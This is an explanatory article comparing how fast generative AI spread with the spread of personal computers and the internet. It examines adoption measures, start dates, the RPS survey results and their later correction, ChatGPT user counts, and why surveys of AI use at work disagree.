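# Speed of generative AI adoption compared with personal computers and the internet

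## How is the speed of adoption measured, and what did the older charts show?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt. The best-known examples are Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Economists and technology companies often compare the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer (PC) and the internet, and they usually conclude that generative AI has spread faster. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that generative AI reached close to 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market introduction, faster than the PC or the internet. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported the same pattern, based on a U.S. survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

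Economists care how quickly and how much people and firms use an invention because it raises output only once it is used. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied two centuries of data on how technologies spread between countries. They found that late arrival accounts for a significant part of the income gap that opened between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, and that the gap widened in the twentieth century because poor countries made less use of the technologies they already had.

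### What an adoption rate counts

An adoption rate is the share of a stated group that uses or owns a technology at a given date. The group may be adults, workers, households or firms, and the choice can change the rate severalfold. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three U.S. surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, according to the Census Bureau's business survey. About 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work, and a survey of senior leaders at firms produced an estimate of 78 percent. These figures can all be right. Most firms are small, so a count of firms gives little weight to the large ones where many people work, and an employee may use a chatbot that the firm never officially adopted.

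Owning a technology also differs from using it. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the official monthly U.S. labor survey, included questions about computers in 1984, 1989, 1993 and 1997. *Computer Use in the United States* (Newburger, 1999) reported that 36.6 percent of households had a computer in October 1997. Larger households were more likely to have one, so the share of adults living with a computer was higher, at 40.7 percent. Of those adults, 70.9 percent used it, or about 29 percent of all adults. Counting use at home, work or school, 47.1 percent of adults used a computer. The 1997 adoption rate could therefore be given as 29, 37, 41 or 47 percent, depending on the measure. The choice of measure mattered even more in 1984, when 8.2 percent of households had a computer but 18.3 percent of adults used one.

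None of these rates measures intensity of use, which is how much adopters use a technology, counted in days, hours, messages or tasks. Someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

Comparing adoption speeds also requires a start date for each technology. Some authors use the year it was invented, and others use the year the first mass-market product was released, which can be decades later.

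### The S-curve and two ways to compare

Adoption rates tend to trace an S over time, with a slow beginning, a steep middle and a flat end. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the standard treatment to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn among farmers in the American Midwest. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

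$$Y_t = \frac{\delta_1}{1 + e^{-(\delta_2 + \delta_3 t)}}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the adoption rate at time $t$, $\delta_1$ is the ceiling that the rate eventually approaches, $\delta_3$ sets how steeply it climbs, and $\delta_2$ shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption grows fastest when it is at half its ceiling. Economists explain the curve's shape in several ways. Some stress differences among adopters. For example, a large firm with skilled staff may gain from a machine years before a small one does. Others treat adoption more like an epidemic, in which each new user makes the technology more familiar to people who have not tried it.

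A curve with three parameters is hard to summarize as a single speed, and in practice people compare technologies in two ways. One is time to threshold, the number of years from the start date until a fixed share of the population, often a quarter, has the technology. The other is a same-age comparison of two technologies' adoption rates, taken the same number of years after each one's start date. The two methods can give conflicting results, as these invented figures for two technologies show.

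| Years since start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A (percent) | 8 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| Technology B (percent) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 27 | 38 |

At age three, 20 percent of the population uses A and 10 percent uses B. But B passes 25 percent in its fifth year, and A does so only in its sixth. A started faster and may be close to its ceiling, while B is still accelerating. If B's first two years were a period of prototypes and hobbyists, and an analyst starts its clock when the first mass-market version goes on sale, B's rate at age three becomes 27 percent. B is then faster by both methods, even though its number of users hasn't changed.

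The methods also need different data. Time to threshold works only for technologies that have reached the threshold. A same-age comparison works for a young technology, but it requires survey data on the older one at the same age. That is an obstacle for the PC, since the first CPS figure dates from 1984. If PC adoption is counted from 1975, the CPS has no data for the first eight years.

### The Dallas Fed's table of 1997

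Much of the popular belief that technologies spread ever faster resembles an exhibit that W. Michael Cox and Richard Alm drew up for *The Economy at Light Speed*, the essay in the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's *1996 Annual Report* (1997). They argued that official growth statistics missed much of the benefit of new technology and that Americans had good reason for optimism about the coming decades. Faster diffusion was part of their case. New products start out expensive and awkward, they wrote, then become cheaper and easier to use, and modern communications speed up the process.

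Cox and Alm's exhibit, "The Newer, the Faster", gives the number of years each product took to spread from invention to a quarter of the population. The table below repeats those figures and adds the implied calendar year and the quantity they counted for each product.

| Product | Year invented | Years to a quarter | Implied year | Quantity counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1873 | 46 | 1919 | Households |
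| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 1911 | Households |
| Automobile | 1886 | 55 | 1941 | Motor vehicles per person aged 16 and over |
| Airplane | 1903 | 64 | 1967 | Air miles per person, relative to 1996 |
| Radio | 1906 | 22 | 1928 | Households |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 1952 | Households |
| VCR | 1952 | 34 | 1986 | Households |
| Microwave oven | 1953 | 30 | 1983 | Households |
| PC | 1975 | 16 | 1991 | Households |
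| Cell phone | 1983 | 13 | 1996 | Phones per registered passenger car |
| Internet | 1991 | 7 | 1998 | Households |

The title fits the figures only loosely. Radio took 22 years, and the next three products in order of invention all took longer. Most of the apparent acceleration comes from the last three rows, which also have the most problems.

Part of the problem is the measures in the right-hand column, which come from a footnote to the exhibit. For the airplane, Cox and Alm divided air miles per person by the 1996 level, so the 64 years end when Americans flew a quarter as many miles per person as they did in 1996. This ratio does not measure how many people had ever flown, and a later benchmark year with more flying would have made the airplane's adoption look even slower. The cell phone's 13 years end when there was one phone for every four registered cars. These ratios may be reasonable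 substitutes where household data were missing, but they are not shares of the population, so a ranking that mixes them with household rates compares different quantities.

The internet's figure has a simpler flaw. It must be a projection, because seven years from 1991 is 1998, a year after the report appeared. The essay's main text makes only the more cautious claim that the internet was coming into commercial use even faster than the PC or the cell phone. The projection was good, though. NTIA's *Household Access*, a report from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, put internet access at 18.6 percent of households in 1997 and 26.2 percent in 1998.

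The 16-year figure for the PC is less well supported. It implies that a quarter of households had one by 1991, but the CPS figures in Newburger are 15.0 percent for 1989 and 22.8 percent for 1993, which suggests roughly 19 percent in 1991. NTIA gives 24.1 percent for 1994 and 36.6 percent for 1997. A straight line between those two points crosses 25 percent early in 1995, about 20 years after the start date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) survey of consumer spending also points to a date later than 1991, with computers in 15 percent of households in 1990 and 35 percent in 1997. However, *Access and Use Issues*, an online overview of computer access, cites one study that put computers in 27 percent of American homes in 1992, which would fit the Dallas figure. But the official surveys agree closely with each other, and 20 years looks like the better estimate for household ownership.

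Counting use instead of ownership shortens the PC's time to reach 25 percent adoption from 20 years to about 12, measured from 1975. The share of adults who used a computer anywhere rose from 18.3 percent in 1984 to 28.1 percent in 1989, so it passed 25 percent around 1987.

The choice of start date distorts the comparison at least as much. Cox and Alm dated the VCR to 1952, though by their own account fewer than 1 percent of households had one as late as 1971. They dated the cell phone to 1983, close to its commercial launch. Comin and Mestieri use earlier invention dates for the three newest products: 1973 for the PC and the cell phone, and 1983 for the internet. With those dates, and with the official data for the PC, the PC took about 22 years to reach 25 percent adoption, the cell phone 23 and the internet 15, compared with 22 for radio. The internet is still the fastest, but adoption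 no longer speeds up steadily from one product to the next. The remaining pattern is rougher, with electricity, the telephone, the car and the airplane taking 35 years or more and everything after them taking less.

A later Dallas Fed chart includes generative AI, although it does not update the 1997 exhibit. Yousuf and Leigh, in *Texas firms open to AI as tariff work-around strategy*, found that 36 percent of the Texas firms in a May 2025 survey used generative AI, up from 20 percent in April 2024. By their count, the PC took slightly more than a decade to reach the same rate, and the internet took four years. They count from the first mass-market products, which for the internet means 1995, four years later than in the Cox and Alm table. Using that date would cut the older table's seven years to three. The generative AI figure is also a share of firms in one state, and the article's text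 does not specify whether the PC and internet rates describe firms, households or people, so the comparison is weak support for any claim about the public at large. The Dallas Fed's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (2026) reports further growth in the bank's surveys, with two-thirds of Texas firms using AI in May 2026, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Those two figures cover AI of every kind.

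### Have adoption lags really shortened?

Economic studies using far more data than Cox and Alm had generally support the idea behind "The Newer, the Faster". Comin and Hobijn (2008) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner. Comin and Mestieri extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The lag was 130 years for mechanical spindles, 49 for the telephone, 36 for cars, 14 for PCs and 6 for the internet.

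An adoption lag in this sense is the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, not the time it takes to reach a quarter of the population. Records of the arrival are often missing, so Comin and Mestieri infer the date from the shape of the adoption curve. They take the number of units in a country (telephones, say) or the output made with a technology (tons of steel) and adjust for national income. On a logarithmic scale, the resulting curve rises steeply at first and then straightens out, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently.

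This method lets them separate lag from intensity. If a country's lag is ten years longer, its curve shifts sideways and it reaches every level of use ten years later. Lower intensity shifts the curve down, so two countries that began in the same year settle at different levels of use even after the adjustment for income. For each year later that a technology was invented, its lag was about 1 percent shorter, and the decline was steeper outside the West, so poor countries have been catching up in timing. But the average country used a technology only 47 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and that gap is wider for recent technologies than for old ones. In an earlier working paper, Comin and Mestieri attributed around 40 percent of the variation in income per person between countries to intensity, which a chart of adoption dates doesn't show.

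Fink and colleagues extended this work to more recent years, covering 31 technologies and finding an average lag of 41 years. They put the lag at 8 years for 2G mobile networks, 7 for 3G and 2 for 4G. Newer technologies do not always spread faster, though. The lag is 56 years for solar power, which they date from a 1954 laboratory cell, and 37 years for electric cars, which they date from a 1973 prototype. Part of the shortening may also be due to when the data end. 4G dates from 2009 and the series ends in 2023, so no country in the sample could show a lag of more than 14 years, whereas the lag for spindles could be as long as two centuries.

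Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use 4G at 135 percent of the intensity of advanced ones, a reversal of the historical pattern. But for mobile networks, they count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not that person owns a phone.

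## Has generative AI spread faster than the PC and the internet in U.S. surveys?

The most direct U.S. test is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). Bick and colleagues asked people about generative AI in nearly the same words that the government used to ask about computers in 1984, then compared the answers for the two technologies at the same age. They have revised the paper several times. The results below come from the February 2025 version, and a later correction raised some of them.

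### How the survey works

The data come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of U.S. adults aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020. It follows the timing and structure of the CPS, and often its exact wording. In October 1984 the CPS asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?", and asked a similar question about use at home. The RPS asks, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and then asks about use outside the job. Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user. Before these questions, the survey briefly defines generative AI and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. In 2024 it also asked respondents whether they had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the rest, which affected the results.

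The more than 10,000 people surveyed in August and November 2024 were not a random sample of Americans. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, invites participants from a panel of about 15 million people who signed up online. They can earn $1.65 to $2.75 for a completed survey, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Qualtrics chooses whom to invite so that the sample resembles the country in age, sex, education, income and similar traits, and it drops people who answer too quickly. Bick and colleagues then weight the answers by raking, which repeatedly adjusts the weights until the sample matches the Current Population Survey (CPS) on every chosen trait, including employment and occupation. The weighted sample also comes close to the CPS on earnings, which they did not use in the weighting.

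Weighting cannot remove every bias, since people who answer online surveys for money may be more comfortable with software than others of the same age and schooling. To check, Bick and colleagues ran their questions in December 2024 in the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which uses a different online panel. Overall use was 40.7 percent in that survey, compared with 39.6 percent in the RPS. The close match makes it unlikely that something peculiar to the Qualtrics panel skewed the RPS estimate, but a bias common to online panels or a fault in the questions would affect both surveys.

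A Pew Research Center survey is a better test of the panel because Pew sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29 percent in the RPS at least six months later. The similar figures are reassuring, but the comparison is loose because use was growing between the two surveys and the later correction raised the RPS figure for ChatGPT by about four points.

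### Results two years after ChatGPT

Bick and colleagues count each technology's age from its first mass-market product. They date the PC from the release of the IBM PC in August 1981 and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT. They date the internet from April 1995, when the National Science Foundation shut down its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic. The table shows the percentage of people using each technology.

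| | Generative AI, 2024 (year 2) | Computers, 1984 (year 3) | Internet, 1997 (year 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 39.6 | 20 | 20 |
| At work (employed people) | 26.5 | 25 | No data |
| Outside work | 33.7 | 5 | No data |

Overall, about twice as many people used generative AI as had used either the PC or the internet at a similar point after launch, even though the PC had been out a year longer. But almost all of the lead over the PC came from use outside work. Rates of use at work were nearly equal, so the 2024 figures do not show that generative AI entered American workplaces much faster than computers did. Bick and colleagues suggest that cost explains part of the difference, since households had to buy a PC, while ChatGPT has a free version.

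About 40 percent of workers with a college degree used generative AI, twice the rate among those without one, and the gap for computers in 1984 was similar. Men were more likely than women to use generative AI (29.1 percent to 23.5 percent), whereas women had been more likely than men to use computers (29.6 percent to 21.6 percent). Secretaries and other office staff, most of them women, were among the first to work with computers.

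### Do the old figures measure the same thing?

The CPS did not ask people whether they used the internet until 2001, six years after the start date. For earlier years, Bick and colleagues use estimates of internet use from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, based on subscriber data from regulators and service providers. The two series agree closely in the years when they overlap.

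The ITU covers people of all ages, though, and the RPS covers only those aged 18 to 64. Young children and retired people were probably online less than everyone else in 1997, so the ITU figure likely understates internet use among working-age adults. The error is too small to change the ranking. Roughly three-fifths of Americans were aged 18 to 64 at the time, so even if nobody outside that group had been online, 20 percent of the population would have been about 33 percent of the group, still below 39.6 percent.

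The 1984 figure may overstate PC use at work because the CPS asked about "a computer", which need not mean a personal one. The wording doesn't exclude mainframe terminals, which offices had been using since well before 1981. An airline agent who used one could truthfully answer yes, yet Bick and colleagues plot the result as PC adoption. If terminal users made up a large part of the 25 percent, then fewer people used PCs at work in 1984 than the chart suggests, and generative AI was ahead at work as well. The survey can't show how many there were. The gap between 25 percent at work and 5 percent at home might partly reflect terminal use, but offices also had more money for PCs and more reason to buy them.

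The questions about use outside work don't match exactly either. The CPS covered only use at home, while the RPS counts use anywhere outside the job, including on a phone. The 5 percent would therefore leave out a student who used a computer only on campus in 1984. Such omissions can hardly account for a gap of almost 29 points.

Possible bias in the online panel matters much more for the work comparison than for the overall one. If the RPS overstated use by a quarter, the true overall rate in 2024 would be about 32 percent, still well above 20 percent. The rate at work would be about 21 percent, below the rate for computers in 1984.

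### Would other start dates change the ranking?

Bick and colleagues acknowledge that their start dates are choices. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, but the researchers chose the IBM PC because it was the first computer to sell more than a million units. They also set the dates partly by asking ChatGPT for the first mass-market product of each technology.

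Other start dates would also be reasonable. Cox and Alm dated the internet to 1991. Generative AI existed before ChatGPT, since OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018 and opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020.

The table below recomputes how long each technology took to reach about 40 percent of its population, using approximate dates from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a St. Louis Fed blog post by Bick, Blandin and Deming. They put the internet at that level about five years after its start date and the PC about twelve years after, or around 2000 and 1993 respectively. Only the first row reflects their own choice of dates, and the others are illustrations.

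| Start dates (generative AI, internet, PC) | Generative AI | Internet | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, 1995, 1981 | 2 years | 5 years | 12 years |
| 2022, 1991, 1977 | 2 years | 9 years | 16 years |
| 2018, 1991, 1977 | 6 years | 9 years | 16 years |
| 2018, 1995, 1981 | 6 years | 5 years | 12 years |

Generative AI ranks first in every row except the last, where it falls just behind the internet. The PC ranks third in every row. The last row is hard to defend because it dates generative AI from a research model that few people could use, but dates the internet from its commercial opening. If GPT-3 were the starting point, generative AI would have taken four years and would be slightly ahead of the internet.

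The comparison at work depends more on the start dates chosen. Computers took seven years from 1977 to reach 25 percent of workers, which makes generative AI look much faster. But if generative AI is counted from GPT-3 and the PC from a later date, the PC was arguably quicker, reaching 25 percent in its third year, while generative AI reached 26.5 percent in its fourth.

### Why the 2024 figure rose from 40 to 45 percent

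In the June 2025 draft of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and colleagues still reported that nearly 40 percent of working-age adults used generative AI in late 2024. In the October 2025 revision, they raised the figure for the same period to 45 percent. They based the change on an experiment with the survey's wording, without surveying the same people again, and describe the experiment in the online appendix to the published paper.

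In August 2025, Bick and colleagues randomly split respondents into two groups. The first group got the old sequence, which began by asking whether they had heard of generative AI. The second was first asked whether they used it, and those who said no could give never having heard of it as the reason. Measured awareness was 79.6 percent in the first group and 88.4 percent in the second. Among people who had heard of generative AI, the share who used it was similar in both groups, so the old sequence had been screening out some users at the first question. The researchers suspect that some respondents said they had not heard of it because they guessed this would shorten the survey.

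They then gave users more weight in the 2024 waves, which added five to six points to the reported rates. The size of the correction is plausible. If awareness was really 88.4 percent instead of 79.6 percent, and the same share of people who were aware of generative AI used it, the usage rate would rise from 39.6 percent to 44 percent.

The correction's main weakness is that it assumes the bias was as large in 2024 as when it was measured in 2025. In support of that assumption, the share claiming awareness under the old question sequence barely moved over that year, from 79.4 to 79.6 percent, even though use was climbing fast. That would be odd if the other fifth had all been truly unaware. The correction also makes the comparison with computers fairer, because the leading CPS question asked directly about use.

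Because of the correction, comparing old and new reports overstates growth. The first published figure for August 2024 was 39.4 percent, and *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) gave 54.6 percent for a year later. The difference is 15 points, but adoption grew by 10 points, and the rest comes from the change in method.

The conclusion about work use also changed, but at a different time. In the first version of the paper, Bick and colleagues concluded that generative AI had spread faster than the PC and the internet, without separating work from other use. From February to October 2025, they described adoption at work as "as fast as" the PC's. When *Management Science* published *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* in 2026, the wording was "faster than". The abstracts of the October revision and the published article give the same figures for 2024,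 so new data can't be the reason, and neither abstract explains the change.

"Faster" seems the better description of the corrected numbers, which put work use of generative AI at 33.3 percent in August 2024 and 31.0 percent in November, compared with 25 percent for computers in 1984. In July 2026, the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* still used the older wording, describing generative AI as spreading "as rapidly as" PCs did in the 1980s.

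### Where the series stood in August 2026

The RPS has included questions about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Bick, Blandin and Deming publish the results in two data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and on Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The figures below are percentages and include the correction where it applies.

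| Survey wave | Overall use | Use at work |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6 | 33.3 |
| November 2024 | 46.3 | 31.0 |
| February 2025 | 48.0 | 32.7 |
| May 2025 | 51.9 | 35.1 |
| August 2025 | 54.5 | 37.4 |
| November 2025 | 55.9 | 40.7 |
| February 2026 | 57.9 | 43.4 |
| May 2026 | 61.8 | 45.2 |
| August 2026 | 60.8 | 40.5 |

These later waves strengthen the overall result. Generative AI passed 60 percent about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, while the internet took about seven years from 1995. The PC took about 18 years from 1981, judging by a straight line between the St. Louis Fed's figures of about 40 percent in year 12 and 66 percent in year 20.

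The last row is harder to interpret. Overall use fell by one point between May and August 2026, which could easily be chance in samples of about 5,000. Use at work fell by 4.7 points, back to its November 2025 level. Bick and colleagues had 13,920 employed respondents over four recent waves, or about 3,500 per wave. With random samples of that size, the difference between two waves has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and weighting might raise it to 1.5 or somewhat more. The fall in use at work is roughly three times as large, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

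Other noise is possible, such as a shift in the online panel's mix of people from one quarter to the next, although a sample with fewer AI enthusiasts should have lowered overall use too. A summer lull doesn't fit the 2025 data, which show work use rising between May and August. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) put the share of work hours spent using generative AI at 6.3 percent in May, and that share also fell, to 5.3 percent in August. This doesn't independently confirm the drop in work use, because both measures come from the same respondents.

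Work use also dipped in November 2024, by 2.3 points, and then rose for six waves in a row. The August 2026 drop was twice as large, but it followed a rise of 10.1 points in the year to May 2026. One low reading can't establish a plateau, and the November 2026 wave should be more informative. As of late October 2026, the August wave was the latest on the tracker.

It is also unclear where adoption would level off. Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do. Adoption could therefore still grow a lot, but many workers may also have tried the technology and decided they don't need it.

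The fall also complicates the tracker's claim that generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that PCs took. The tracker dates this claim to August 2026, but it reports that only 40.5 percent of workers used generative AI at work that month. The claim is still correct about the time taken to reach 44 percent, because work use passed that level between February and May 2026, but it doesn't describe use in August. At the August rate, generative AI's speed advantage over PCs would be smaller, because PCs reached 40.5 percent sooner than they reached 44 percent.

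## How fast did ChatGPT gain users, and do other sources agree?

The RPS relies on self-reports, while ChatGPT's user counts come mostly from OpenAI's own records. These counts are probably the adoption figures most people have seen. They show very fast growth, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Users | What the figure counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million | Sign-ups, five days after release | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive |
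| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly users | UBS, a bank |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | 300 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | 700 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Over 1 billion | Active users of all OpenAI products | OpenAI |
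| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | OpenAI |

Analysts at UBS estimated the most famous of these figures, 100 million users in two months, from web traffic data. OpenAI itself announced the 900 million in *Scaling AI for everyone*. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, gave the 1.2 billion figure, which refers to weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). In early December 2026 OpenAI still put the number at more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

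### Why the counts don't form one curve

A count of sign-ups includes everyone who ever opened an account, so it keeps rising even if people stop using ChatGPT. Monthly and weekly counts include only people who used it at least once in that month or week. Someone who opens ChatGPT only on the first of each month is in every monthly count but missing from most weekly ones. The weekly number is therefore always smaller than the monthly one, and nobody outside the company knows by how much.

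The user figures don't form a single growth curve because they measure different things. Altman announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, ten months after UBS had estimated 100 million monthly users. Plotted together, these figures would show no growth over that period. The July 2026 figure covers every OpenAI product, including the programming tool Codex, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

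The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people. Separate work and home accounts inflate the count, while a family sharing a login deflates it. This matters when the count is used to calculate a share of a population, as in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers and academic economists, including David Deming of the RPS team. The paper reported that by July 2025 about 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each, and put the users at around 10 percent of the world's adults. At the same ratio, 1.2 billion users would be about 17 percent.

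The weekly user counts can at least be compared with one another. ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users in August 2024, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*, and 700 million a year later, according to Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*, an average gain of about 42 million a month. Ammon News reported 800 million for October 2025, and from then to November 2026 the gain averaged about 31 million a month. Growth was uneven. OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was still just short of that in late July 2026, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. Yet Fry described a jump from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months that autumn.

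### Other apps are a better comparison than PCs

ChatGPT's early growth depended on devices and internet connections that people had spent decades buying, so it is weak evidence of whether generative AI is a bigger or more useful technology than the PC. A more informative comparison is with other free apps that started with the same advantage.

ChatGPT still does very well in that comparison, but Threads, the social network Meta launched in July 2023, grew faster, signing up 100 million accounts in five days. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a July 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, names Threads and the game Pokémon Go as the most likely exceptions to ChatGPT's lead. Neither is directly comparable to ChatGPT. Instagram users could join Threads with a few taps, and many soon stopped using it. The Pokémon Go figure counts downloads rather than users.

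Comparisons with Facebook, like those with the PC, depend on the start date. BNN Bloomberg says Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006, and announced its billionth monthly user in October 2012, so the six-year figure fits the later start. ChatGPT was faster from either date, even though its count is of weekly users, a stricter measure than Facebook's monthly one. But the ITU estimates that about 2.5 billion people were online in 2012, compared with about 6 billion in 2025. Facebook's billion users therefore equaled around 40 percent of everyone on the internet, while ChatGPT's 1.2 billion equals only about 20 percent.

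### Epoch AI's test against historical trends

Epoch AI also compared ChatGPT with older technologies, but used a different method from Bick and colleagues. It asked whether ChatGPT had spread faster than the long-run trend would predict, using a chart of U.S. household adoption of products from electricity to the internet. Epoch AI measured how many years each product took to reach 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent of households. For each threshold, it then fitted a straight line through the results, from older to newer products, and extended the line to 2022.

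| Threshold | Predicted for a 2022 technology | Epoch AI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT use in the U.S. |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | About 8 years | Just under 2 years |
| 30 percent | About 10.5 years | About 2.5 years |
| 50 percent | About 12 years | Not reached |
| 70 percent | About 13 years | Not reached |

The predictions are less reliable than they look in the table. Epoch AI kept only products that had reached all four thresholds, which excluded the internet, the most relevant product, because the chart's data stop in 2005. It acknowledges that dropping products that never became universal biases the sample. The trend toward faster adoption also appears mainly at the higher thresholds. At 10 percent, the fitted line slopes slightly toward slower adoption, and it is flat when all the products are included. There is therefore little evidence that ChatGPT beat an accelerating trend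 at 10 percent, the threshold it has most clearly passed, although it did beat the average.

The ChatGPT column has problems too. OpenAI had not published weekly users by country, so Epoch AI multiplied the worldwide count by the U.S. share of visits to the ChatGPT website. If Americans visit more often than others, this overstates the number of American users. The column also seems to reach 30 percent too early. Epoch AI's notes give a U.S. share of 15.7 percent and a population of 340 million, so the 500 million users it lists for April 2025 would put the figure at 23 percent. Reaching 30 percent would take about 650 million users, which ChatGPT probably had by early summer.

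Other data support the estimate at 10 percent. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites an RPS result that in late 2024, 18 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past week. The survey covers people aged 18 to 64, who make up about three-fifths of the population, so 18 percent of them would be 11 percent of all Americans even if nobody older or younger had used it.

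Blank and colleagues also studied browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 U.S. households that had agreed to let the measurement company Comscore track them. These records don't depend on OpenAI or on anyone's memory. By the end of 2023, 9.3 percent of the households had visited ChatGPT at least once, and a year later 16.3 percent had. These are household rates, like those in the historical chart, and they imply that ChatGPT passed 10 percent in little more than a year. A single visit is a much weaker sign of adoption than buying a refrigerator, but the records leave out phones and work computers, so the true share of households that had visited was higher.

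None of these faults is nearly large enough to explain a gap between two years and eight. Counting from GPT-3's release in 2020 would add about two years to ChatGPT's times, as Epoch AI points out, but they would still be well below the predictions. It is less certain whether weekly use of a free website is comparable to owning a washing machine.

### Why surveys of AI at work disagree

Generative AI's lead over the PC was always smallest at work, which is also where the surveys disagree most. Allen cites a review of 16 surveys from around mid-2024 that put AI adoption at work anywhere from about 5 to 40 percent. Estimates still varied widely in late 2025.

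| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Firms | Firms using any AI in the last two weeks | 18 |
| Federal Reserve household survey, October 2025 | Individuals | Workers using generative AI on the job | About 25 |
| RPS, November 2025 | Individuals | Workers using generative AI on the job | 41 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior leaders | Workers whose firm uses AI language models | 54 |
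| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior leaders | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78 |

The top and bottom rows differ mostly because one counts firms and the other counts workers. According to Allen, 95 percent of U.S. firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers. If all of these large firms used AI and no other firm did, adoption would be under 1 percent counted by firm, as the Census does, and 56 percent counted by worker.

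Workers also use tools their firms don't supply. In a poll for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 36 percent of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18 percent said their job gave them access to a chatbot. Allen doubts that unofficial use still explains much of the gap between surveys, because so many executives now report adoption themselves.

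The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and the rate that September was just under 10 percent. It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". Reported use in manufacturing rose from about 5 percent in the old series to 12 percent in the new one, presumably because a factory that used a chatbot only for emails could now answer yes. Epoch AI's polling shows a similar effect among individuals. In November 2025, 39 percent of registered voters said they used AI tools at least once or twice a week. But when a poll asked about use in the past week, with separate results for services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, about 57 percent had used at least one, perhaps because people remember a product more readily than a category.

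The reference period has a smaller effect in the RPS than in some other surveys. In November 2025, 40.7 percent of workers in the RPS used generative AI at work, and 35.2 percent had done so in the previous week. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found a larger gap among Korean workers, of whom 51.8 percent had ever used generative AI for work but only 37.4 percent had done so in the past week.

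The 16-point gap between the Federal Reserve's household survey and the RPS is the hardest to explain, because both are surveys of individuals about generative AI, taken at about the same time. A shorter reference period can't explain it, because even the RPS figure for a single week is ten points higher. Differences in sampling may explain part of the gap. The Federal Reserve uses a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses, which should be less prone than the RPS to the bias of online panels. Allen considers the RPS the best source for the share of workers using generative AI, but his comparison didn't include the household survey.

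If the lower figure is right, generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the PC did. That figure is for October 2025, two years and eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The CPS found a similar share of workers, 25 percent, using computers in October 1984, three years and two months after the release of the IBM PC. Both figures come from random samples. Generative AI might still be slightly ahead, because the 1984 figure includes people using mainframe terminals.

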